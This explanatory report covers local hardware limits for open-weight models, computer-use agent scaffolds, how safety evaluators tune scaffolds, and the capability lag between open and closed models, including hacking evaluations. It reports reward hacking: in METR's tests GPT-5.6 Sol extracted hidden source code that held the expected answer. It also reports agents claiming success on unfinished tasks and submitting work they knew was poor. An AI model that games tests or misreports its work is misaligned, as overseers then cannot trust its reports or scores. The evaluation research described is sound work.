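Memory limits which models can run. GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters take about 372 GB even at four bits each. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer built for running models, has 128 GB, of which Belcak and colleagues could use about 109 GB. In *Hibana*, Emara, Chang and colleagues (2026) fitted Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on this machine. The model outscores the closed GPT-5.5 on a general index of model ability. They found that a model of that level first fitted on the machine about four months after GPT-5.5's release.

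Once a model fits in memory, its speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read its parameters, because a conventional model uses all of them to produce each token. The DGX Spark reads at most 273 GB per second, so a 27-billion-parameter model stored in four bits, or 13.5 GB, can't exceed about 20 tokens per second with ordinary one-token-at-a-time generation. Running several attempts in parallel raises the total output because one reading of the parameters can serve them all. Models like Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use only some of their parameters for each token, but parallel attempts need different parts, so sharing saves less.

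*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) gives the figures for a small model running on a laptop with a standard software library. The figures for the large model are from Emara and colleagues, who ran it on a DGX Spark before applying a faster method that slightly lowers accuracy.

| Model and machine | Parallel attempts | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each attempt |
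|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, laptop | 4 | 87 | 22 |
| The same | 8 | 87 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DGX Spark | 16 | 330 | 21 |
| The same | 64 | 702 | 11 |

Suppose each attempt writes 100,000 tokens, and ignore the time for reading input and running tools. The DGX Spark would finish 16 attempts in about 81 minutes and 64 in two and a half hours. Attempts can run at the same time, but the steps within one have to run in order because each depends on the result of the last. If each of the 16 attempts wrote four times as much, they would take nearly five and a half hours. For the same number of tokens, a local machine therefore finishes many short attempts much sooner than a few long ones. Max effort is slow for an agent for this reason, since Kimi K3 wrote 6.6 times as much reasoning at max as at low in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

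Running more attempts in parallel stops increasing total output once the machine is saturated. The laptop produced no more with eight attempts than with four. In *AgentServe* (2026), the total output of a workstation graphics card running models of 3 to 8 billion parameters levelled off at about six agents.

Ordinary processors can hold larger models than most graphics cards, but are far slower. In *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model ran at 2.36 tokens per second on a desktop processor and at 0.62 on an older laptop. An attempt of 100,000 tokens would take about 12 hours on the desktop and almost two days on the laptop.

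How much the delay matters depends on whether someone is waiting for the result. When Sun and colleagues included the user's time, valued at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, the cost of an easy repair by GPT-5.6 Sol at top effort rose from $1.24 to $4.62. Someone who leaves the machine running overnight doesn't have that expense, and a delay of hours is small compared with a capability lag of several months.

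Every parallel attempt also needs memory for its own conversation. The laptop ran out of memory at six attempts of 16,000 tokens each. An agent waiting for a tool still occupies memory, so Emara and colleagues move its stored state to the computer's solid-state drive. With this and their other changes, the DGX Spark completed up to 3.4 times as many agentic tasks per hour as with established software. Better software can therefore ease a local operator's limits without a better model.

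Shorter conversations would help as well. Belcak and colleagues found that regularly condensing the conversation to keep it within roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens caused little or no loss of accuracy on long tasks. Their main experiments used the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may write better summaries of their own work than a model small enough for a desktop computer.

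## Computer-use agents on open-weight models

Unlike a coding agent, which works with text, a computer-use agent gets a screenshot of an ordinary desktop, chooses a mouse or keyboard action, and receives a new screenshot after the scaffold carries it out. To click a Save button, it must give the button's position on the screen. A click that misses slightly may do nothing or open the wrong menu, and the next screenshot may not make the mistake obvious. Many actions, such as sending a message, are also hard to reverse.

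A computer-use agent has to plan, which means deciding what to do next, and ground its actions, which means finding the right place on the screen. One model can do both, or a scaffold can divide them between two models. *DeskForge* (2026) describes a set-up in which the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B looks at the screenshot, chooses the type of action and any text to type, and writes a description of the target without giving coordinates. A second model turns the description into a position.

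Small open-weight models are fairly good at grounding, which means locating things in a screenshot. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 12 benchmarks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests only grounding, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.4% and the closed GPT-5.5 scored 74.5%, though GPT-5.5 led by 11 points on another grounding test. On OSWorld's complete desktop tasks, Qwen scored 59.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.1%. On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.1, they scored 2.4% and 38.6%. Most of the gap between these two models on long tasks must therefore come from something other than grounding.

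### Choosing among whole attempts

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, run each task several times and pick one attempt. Their scaffold, Agent S3, lets the model click and type, or hand over jobs such as bulk edits to a coding agent that writes and runs short programs. A second system, Behavior Judge, then compares the attempts in three steps:

1. For each action, a model looks at the screenshots before and after it and writes down what changed. For mouse actions, the first screenshot has a marker at the pointer's target, and the second comes with an enlarged view of that area.
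2. The system joins these notes into a short narrative of the attempt and adds the first and last screenshots.
3. A judge model reads the narratives of all the attempts side by side and picks one.

With ten attempts per task on OSWorld, this raised GPT-5 from an average of 62.6% to 69.9%, a gain of 7.3 points, and GPT-5 Mini from 49.8% to 60.2%, a gain of 10.4 points. Both models are closed. The gain depended on comparing the attempts with each other, since a method that scored each attempt separately brought GPT-5 Mini to only 50.4%.

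With ten attempts each, GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini shrinks from 12.8 points to 9.7. GPT-5 Mini's larger gain is partly due to GPT-5, which judged both models' attempts.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran the open-weight Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B ten times per task, and tried different models as narrator and judge:

| Writes the narratives | Picks the attempt | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (average attempt) | Nobody | 33.3% |
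| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | GPT-5 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 51.5% |

When each model judges its own attempts, Qwen3-VL gains 7.6 points and GPT-5 gains 7.3, so the gap between them stays at about 29 points. Having GPT-5 narrate and judge Qwen3-VL's attempts more than doubles Qwen3-VL's gain, but the result is still 11 points below a single attempt by GPT-5. As with terminal tasks, someone with access to GPT-5 would do better to give it the task. That might also be cheaper, since a GPT-5 attempt costs $0.72 on average, while narrating ten Qwen3-VL attempts costs $1.10 if the $0.11 figure for GPT-5's narration covers one attempt.

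Even a strong judge can miss small visual details. In one case, the narrative recorded a colour setting of −17 as 17. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model makes such mistakes when it judges finished work from screenshots and the agent's log. The model agreed with human reviewers on 95 of 120 tasks, while programs that read the application's state agreed on 113. For example, the model could miss that an agent had typed two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones.

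Behavior Judge also needs every attempt to start from the same state. Copies of a virtual machine provide this for local files, but two attempts that share an online shopping cart can still interfere with each other. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) simulate the attempts instead. A model predicts the result of each action after looking up the relevant records in the real system, which it can read but not change. With the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator, success on the hardest AppWorld tasks rose from 33% with one simulated attempt to 64% with 16. But AppWorld returns text, and predicting what a whole screen will look like is probably much harder.

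### Extra computation on small local models

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on OSWorld. Two were general models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and two were specialized for computer use, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-7B.

Showing the models earlier screenshots helped more than any other change and needed the least extra compute. When the models saw only the current screenshot, they solved about 18% of the tasks on average. They could not tell whether their last click had worked, and sometimes clicked the same menu items over and over. Adding one earlier screenshot raised the average to over 25%, and adding four raised it to 28.6%. Adding eight used more tokens and gave 27.2%, though the difference from 28.6% may be due to chance.

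More history also changed how the agents failed. Fewer attempts ran out of steps, but more ended with the agent reporting success on an unfinished task. Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 had the same effect. The Qwen models improved somewhat between 15 and 50 steps, but otherwise costs kept rising while success hardly changed, since an agent that doesn't notice its mistake just has more time to build on it.

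Lee and Choi then split planning from grounding, using one of the Qwen models to plan and GTA-1-7B, a model specialised in grounding, to locate the targets. This pair had a lower success rate than the same Qwen model working alone. The planner sometimes left out a required section or wrote the action in the wrong format, so the scaffold could not pass it on. Generating several plans at each step and choosing one reduced these errors and recovered part of the loss, but it used far more tokens, and the success rate always stayed below that of the single model.

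The split may have failed because the planner was no better than the agent it replaced. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that a much stronger planner, the closed model GPT-5, raised the share of tasks solved within five attempts by 8.6 points for OpenCUA-7B and 2.5 points for the larger OpenCUA-32B. Dividing the work can therefore help a small model, but these gains came from a closed model that a purely local system doesn't have.

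### Do these techniques really work only for strong models?

The two main studies mostly tested different techniques, and where they tested the same ones, the strong and small models behaved much alike. The apparent pattern across the studies, that extra computation helps strong models but not small ones, may therefore reflect the choice of techniques rather than the strength of the models.

Choosing among whole attempts helped Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B about as much as it helped GPT-5, even when Qwen judged its own attempts. Lee and Choi did not test this technique. Longer runs also helped GPT-5 only slightly. On WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, doubling the limit from 50 to 100 steps raised GPT-5's score in Agent S3 from 49.0% to 50.2%.

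An extra layer of planning also hurt GPT-5's performance. Agent S3's predecessor had a manager that set subgoals and a worker that carried them out. Removing the manager raised GPT-5's OSWorld score from 48.8% to 57.9% and cut model calls by 44%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explain that subgoals can become outdated as the screen changes, whereas a single agent can change its plan at any step. Splitting work between a manager and a worker is different from separating planning and grounding, but both add a point where instructions can go wrong.

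Longer reasoning seems to affect strong and small models differently. Zhou and colleagues found that it improved GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on desktop, browser and mobile tasks, and that the models' runs grew longer because they checked their work before finishing. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.8-27B gained 15 points on mobile tasks but lost 6.3 points on desktop tasks, where its runs became 53% shorter. Reasoning may have made it more likely to stop desktop tasks without checking its work.

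### Scores on unfamiliar software

Most of these results come from OSWorld, and developers have had years to train models for tasks like those it contains. OpenComputer, from May 2026, has 1,000 new tasks in 33 desktop applications. Programs check each result, with an average of 6.9 checks per task, and a task counts as solved only if all of them pass. Wei and colleagues set the results beside published scores on OSWorld-Verified:

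| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 72.5% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 73.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 56.2% | 32.3% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 52.3% | 5.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B (open-weight) | 46.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open-weight) | 41.8% | 7.8% |

Every model scores lower on OpenComputer than on OSWorld-Verified, partly because OpenComputer's designers rejected short and simple tasks. The ranking also changes, which greater difficulty alone doesn't explain. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B trails Qwen3.5-27B by 4 points on OSWorld-Verified and by 27 on OpenComputer, where it also falls behind EvoCUA-8B. The most likely reason is that GUI-OWL's training fitted OSWorld unusually well. The published OSWorld-Verified scores also come from other scaffolds, which may have suited the models better.

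Kimi K2.6, the only very large open-weight model in the table, holds up much better. It trails GPT-5.4 by about 2 points on OSWorld-Verified and 9.5 on OpenComputer.

Newer and larger open-weight models have not closed the gap. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests agents on 305 tasks that average nine subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. Some tasks use applications or versions of Linux that OSWorld lacks. GPT-5.6 Sol judges whether an attempt met each subgoal, and it agrees with human annotators 94% of the time. The best closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 77.7% of the tasks, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, completed 55.1%. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, completed 39.3%. MiniMax M3 completed 28.9%, compared with 75.2% on OSWorld.

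The best-performing open-weight model has only 125 billion parameters, and Emara and colleagues fitted it on a desktop machine. For this kind of work, someone with modest hardware may therefore lose nothing by being unable to run the largest open-weight models.

Some of the low scores may come from the scaffold. Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks and 42% of Kimi K3's brought the model closer to its current subgoal, compared with 83% for Qwen3.8-27B and 93% for Claude Opus 4.8. Wang and colleagues saw MiniMax M3 miss simple targets, such as the button that closes a window. They treat this as a weakness of the model, but a scaffold that converts a model's coordinates wrongly would produce the same misses. A 75% score on OSWorld is also hard to reconcile with such poor clicking, even though many tasks there don't depend on clicking. If the conversion is at fault, fixing it could raise the scores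 a lot, as fixing badly fitting scaffolds did in coding.

That kind of repair would do little for Qwen3.8-27B. Its clicks usually work, but it completes only 55% of the feasible subgoals and 32.1% of the tasks.

### Going around the screen

A scaffold can also let a model write code, so that it needs much less clicking. Adding the coding agent to the version of Agent S3 without a manager raised GPT-5's OSWorld score from 57.9% to 62.6%. Qwen-UI-Agent, a July 2026 system, mixes clicks with typed commands. Commands make up 41% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55% on that benchmark's longer successor, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026).

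Wei and colleagues tested a command-only agent on 343 OpenComputer tasks suited to commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, solved 67.2% this way, compared with 73.0% through the screen, and took 141 seconds per task instead of 622. The approach might suit open-weight models even better, because the best of them come much closer to closed models in terminal work than in operating a desktop. The approach can't help with applications that have no usable commands.

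### Where the threshold may lie

Parameter count poorly predicts whether a model can benefit from more attempts or longer runs. On OSWorld-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B scores 32.1%, while the equally large Qwen3.6-27B scores 10.2%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 55.1%, while Qwen3.5-122B, at almost the same size, scores 16.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that training matters more than size.

Training can also raise scores more than the scaffolds described here. Zhou and colleagues trained the small open-weight Qwen3.5-4B on GPT-5.5's successful trajectories, which increased its score on a copy of OSWorld from 27.1% to 44.8%. Although this experiment didn't test scaffolds, it shows how quickly a better model can overtake the gains from them. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the newer Qwen3.8-27B solved 59.2% of OSWorld in one attempt without help from GPT-5. The older Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B reached 51.5% with ten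 attempts and GPT-5 as narrator and judge, though in an experiment that used a different scaffold.

A more useful threshold is whether the model can detect and recover from its own mistakes. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh et al., 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks across desktop computers, phones and websites. People needed an average of 67.5 steps per task, compared with 15 on OSWorld. If every step carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, a model that solves 59.2% of 15-step tasks would solve about 9% of tasks 4.5 times as long, and a model that solves 80% would solve about 37%. On OS-Omni, Qwen3.8-27B solved almost none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 68.5%. The calculation is only a rough guide because the tasks differ in more than length, but Opus 5.5 did far better than a model that never recovers from errors probably would.

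The threshold therefore depends on the task as well as the model. On short desktop tasks, a model like Qwen3.8-27B succeeds often enough to give a judge good attempts to choose from. On the long tasks of OSWorld 2.1, where it scores 2.4% and Claude Opus 5 scores 63.1%, nearly every attempt fails, so even a perfect judge would have few good ones to choose from. Nobody has repeated Lee and Choi's experiments with the newer open-weight models, which might use extra steps or a separate grounding model better than the four tested originally.

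## What safety evaluators find when they tune scaffolds

Safety evaluators want to know what a determined user could get out of a model, and a test with a poor scaffold underestimates this. For example, an evaluator who tested the open-weight GLM 5.1 only with Zheng and colleagues' minimal adapter would have reported a success rate of 19% instead of 73%. Nobody can add safeguards to copies already downloaded, so evaluators have good reason to improve the scaffold before reporting a score.

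*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the value of such improvements in terms of training compute, the computation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score only with a scaffold, and an unaided model would need training compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means the unaided model would need five times as much training compute.

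The following estimates of how much training compute each technique is worth come from published results rather than new experiments, and many are only lower limits. Toolformer, a model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outscored GPT-3 on questions of fact and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On HumanEval, an agent scaffold was worth more than a 10-fold increase, but it cost about 80 times as much to run as the plain model. Using a verifier to choose among 100 answers to mathematics problems was worth more than a 26-fold increase, at about 200 times the running cost.

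These figures describe models that are now old, and each holds for only one kind of task. A calculator helps with arithmetic, for example, while more training usually improves a model at many things. Davidson and colleagues also found that some techniques worked only in sufficiently large models, so a weak model may not gain as much as a strong one. They advised keeping a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of ability considered dangerous, to leave room for improvements that users discover after a model's release.

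### A large advantage that later shrank

Davidson and colleagues' estimates predate most coding agents. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured how elicitation affects a coding agent's performance. They ran 17 models in a deliberately simple scaffold, with a command shell, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. In this low-elicitation setting, the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. For high elicitation, they took the score of the best public agent known to use the same model, which solved 62.2%.

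Scaffold design accounts for only part of the 29-point difference. The best public agents often use extra attempts or other extra computation, and many contain prompts written specifically for repairing software. The 50-message limit may also have lowered the simple agent's score.

Pimpale and colleagues used the trend up to early 2025 to forecast January 2026 scores of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. Their forecasts for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, were closer together, at 55% and 66%. They thought the gap was smaller because people had put far less work into scaffolds for Cybench.

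AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) followed the same comparison over time, between the strongest model in a minimal scaffold and the strongest agent built on any outside developer's scaffold. The advantage of the better scaffolds peaked in late 2024, and the latest tests showed signs that the gap was narrowing. Before that, even a new generation of models in the minimal scaffold scored below the previous generation's best agent, so a good scaffold raised scores on this benchmark more than a new model did.

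AISI puts the peak at an "almost 40% increase in average success rate", which could mean 40 percentage points or a score 1.4 times as high. Pimpale and colleagues' figures don't show which is right. If the best agent scored 62.2%, the minimal one would have scored about 22% on the first reading and 44% on the second, and their simple scaffold scored 33%, halfway between. The peak advantage is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, but it was large on either reading.

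### METR's scaffolds against commercial ones

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs.

Before measuring a model, METR tries scaffolds on a small set of development tasks, picks one and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Using separate tasks avoids a weakness of several of the scaffold searches described earlier, in which a scaffold could get credit for fitting the tasks used to tune it.

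METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, the model first writes advice on strategy, then proposes several actions and rates them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. Critics suspected that these scaffolds understated what models could do in commercial products, whose developers have worked on them much longer.

In February, METR (2026) ran two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It resampled its data many times and recalculated the horizons to estimate the role of chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so METR's Triframe scaffold may have suited GPT-5 better, though the difference is not statistically significant.

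The commercial scaffolds' intended use seems to explain the tie better than a shortage of tokens does. People normally use these scaffolds interactively and check the work as it proceeds, but METR's tasks involve no human user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed METR's preliminary result.

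The test could have missed moderate differences. METR describes its set-up of the commercial scaffolds as rough and thinks small changes, such as prompting models not to give up early, could help. METR also apparently paired each model with the better suited of its own two scaffolds. Time-horizon estimates are also imprecise, and METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's between 75 and 350 minutes. But earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement from commercial scaffolds, so a very large advantage is unlikely.

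Tuning can also raise a score for the wrong reason. In June, METR (2026) estimated that the closed GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator who kept the highest-scoring scaffold might therefore choose one that encourages cheating, so METR searches the runs for cheating and has people review suspicious cases.

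### Time horizons for open-weight models

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case of an open-weight model needing a better scaffold than its closed rivals. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that a simple scaffold that worked well for most leading models was not enough for DeepSeek-V3, which sometimes kept repeating the same action or invented the output of a command. METR thought that DeepSeek had not trained the model to work as an agent, and that it tended to act as a chatbot instead.

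Switching to a version of Triframe that proposes six commands at every step significantly improved DeepSeek-V3's performance. The model then reached a time horizon of about 30 minutes, comparable to those of closed models from mid-2024. METR called this basic elicitation and spent less time on it than on elicitation for other models.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, METR spent just under a week on tuning. R1 had no built-in way to call tools, so METR had it write commands in marked blocks of text. METR also kept the conversation short by removing the model's earlier reasoning. These changes noticeably improved results on the development tasks. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports a final horizon of slightly over 35 minutes, compared with slightly under 33 for V3 on the same tasks. R1's long reasoning therefore added little, and METR thought more work on the scaffold might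 add more.

METR also tested both open-weight models on six machine-learning research tasks, running each model repeatedly for 30 minutes at a time and keeping the best result. With 16 hours per task, or 32 runs, each model roughly matched what the closed model o1 did in one hour. Both did worse than o1 overall.

In a forum post, louismegatron uses METR's older data to argue that Chinese open-weight models can match the time horizons of leading closed ones if they get two attempts at each task, and still cost less. The comparison gives only the weaker model a second attempt and assumes that someone can recognise which attempt succeeded. A second attempt also makes no difference on many tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

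There is little recent evidence of this kind on open-weight models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation reports up to September 2026. The latest report on open-weight models covers DeepSeek and Qwen and dates from June 2025. METR's time-horizon page added the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and, as of September 2026, had added no other open-weight models since.

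### Why scaffolds stopped adding so much

AISI does not claim to know why the advantage of better scaffolds shrank. Scaffolds may have become less useful in general, their builders may need time to adapt to new models, or SWE-bench may be nearly saturated.

Saturation probably explains part of the change. Defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified limit how high any agent can score, so scores from minimal and elaborate scaffolds must converge as they approach that limit. On ARC-AGI-3, which is less saturated, the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 still gained 34 points by rewriting its own scaffold.

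Scaffolds may also matter less because developers have trained newer models to plan, use tools and check their work, which scaffolds used to make them do. DeepSeek-V3 predates such training, and Triframe had to make up for its tendency to act like a chatbot. GPT-5.4, a closed model from early 2026, scored 75.2% on SWE-bench Verified with only a command shell in Lin and colleagues' tests. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that a simple scaffold would score 54% in January of that year. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B averaged 66.4% per attempt in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiments, above the 62.2% of the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. Memorised solutions may have raised the GPT-5.4 and Qwen scores.

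The delay in building scaffolds could produce the same pattern in AISI's comparison. A new model raises the minimal scaffold's score on the day it comes out, but outside developers need months to build a better agent around it. The most recent scores would then look close together even if scaffolds eventually added as much as before. METR's results suggest the delay isn't the whole explanation, because Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over general scaffolds even though Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised them for their own families of models.

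Gundlach, Brown and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, partly because a developer can train a model and design its scaffold together. They analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than the choice of model. But most of their comparisons use one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, so the others would look good if that baseline were poor. Their data also cover too short a period to show whether the effect is growing or shrinking.

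For software repair, training and saturation together seem the most likely explanation. Scaffold builders may be further behind on other kinds of work.

If training now teaches models much of what scaffolds used to do for them, an open-weight model some months behind will benefit once its developers add similar training. Until then, it may gain more from an elaborate scaffold than closed models do, as DeepSeek-V3 did. A test in a simple scaffold will exaggerate the model's lag before that training but measure it fairly afterwards. Many recent open-weight models seem to have reached that point in coding, since Liu and Han found the simplest of their three scaffolds competitive for all six Chinese models they tested.

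If scaffold builders simply need time after a model's release, later models can benefit from their work immediately. Suppose a closed model scores 60% at release, and a year of scaffold work raises this to 70%. An equally capable open-weight model released at the end of that year can score 70% on its first day, and a somewhat weaker one could match the closed model's original 60%. The lag between closed and open-weight models is unchanged when both get the same scaffold, but anyone who judged the danger from the closed model's first test has less time than expected. How much less depends on whether the scaffold is public and works with other models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scaffold closely tailored to one model is less useful to someone who has only the scaffold.

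Scaffolds for hacking, for example, may have had room to improve, since Pimpale and colleagues found little public work on them in early 2025. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised the success rate of an agent using the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on a set of security exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting level, with a budget of eight hours on one H100 chip. Some of the methods they tested involve training the model, so the study is only partly about scaffolds and inference-time compute.

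## Whether the lag behind closed models shrinks

A better scaffold or more inference-time compute leaves defenders with less time only if it lets a downloaded model match a closed model's existing capabilities sooner. Several organisations measure the lag between open and closed models in months, but their figures differ by a factor of more than two, partly because they measure it differently.

### How long the lag is

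Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. To get the four-month figure, Epoch uses a general index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Epoch randomly redraws the benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts the open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws. This test is lenient, and the lag would average six months if the open-weight model needed the higher score outright.

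The measured lag for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, depends heavily on the counting rule. Its score of 151.6 is above GPT-5's (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro's (153.5, November 2025). The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release and five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro's. If Kimi K2.6 also counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro and the GPT-5.2 models under the lenient test, the count starts in February 2026, when stronger closed models appeared, and the lag is about two and a half months.

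Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their most capable models.

Most other measurements give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index built only from hacking benchmarks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

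| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, suite of benchmarks | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | December 2026 | about 3 months |

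These figures don't show a steady trend. AISI's range for the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months. Epoch's general lag grew slightly. In Raschka's data, the lag on the day a model's parameters became public was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

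The lag may grow further. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months. The reasons are tighter American rules on renting out AI chips and closed developers' efforts to stop distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag at release doesn't yet support this forecast.

### Hacking tests

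AISI's tests measure hacking, the skill that worries governments most. One part consists of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier.

The other part tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In an exercise called The Last Ones, the model must complete 32 steps, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than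 Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was not among the best at hacking when it came out seven months earlier.

AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. A scaffold might help with long plans by keeping notes on which machines the model has already searched, but it would help less with a missing skill. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few networks.

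Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. A joint British and American evaluation of it appeared on 23 July.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The network has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts, so a real company would be harder to attack.

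The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which has 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

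The evaluation was preliminary and gives no estimate of the lag in months. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less certain than the other models' because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The scores therefore show what the closed models can do without those safeguards, and an ordinary customer would get less help with hacking than the scores suggest.

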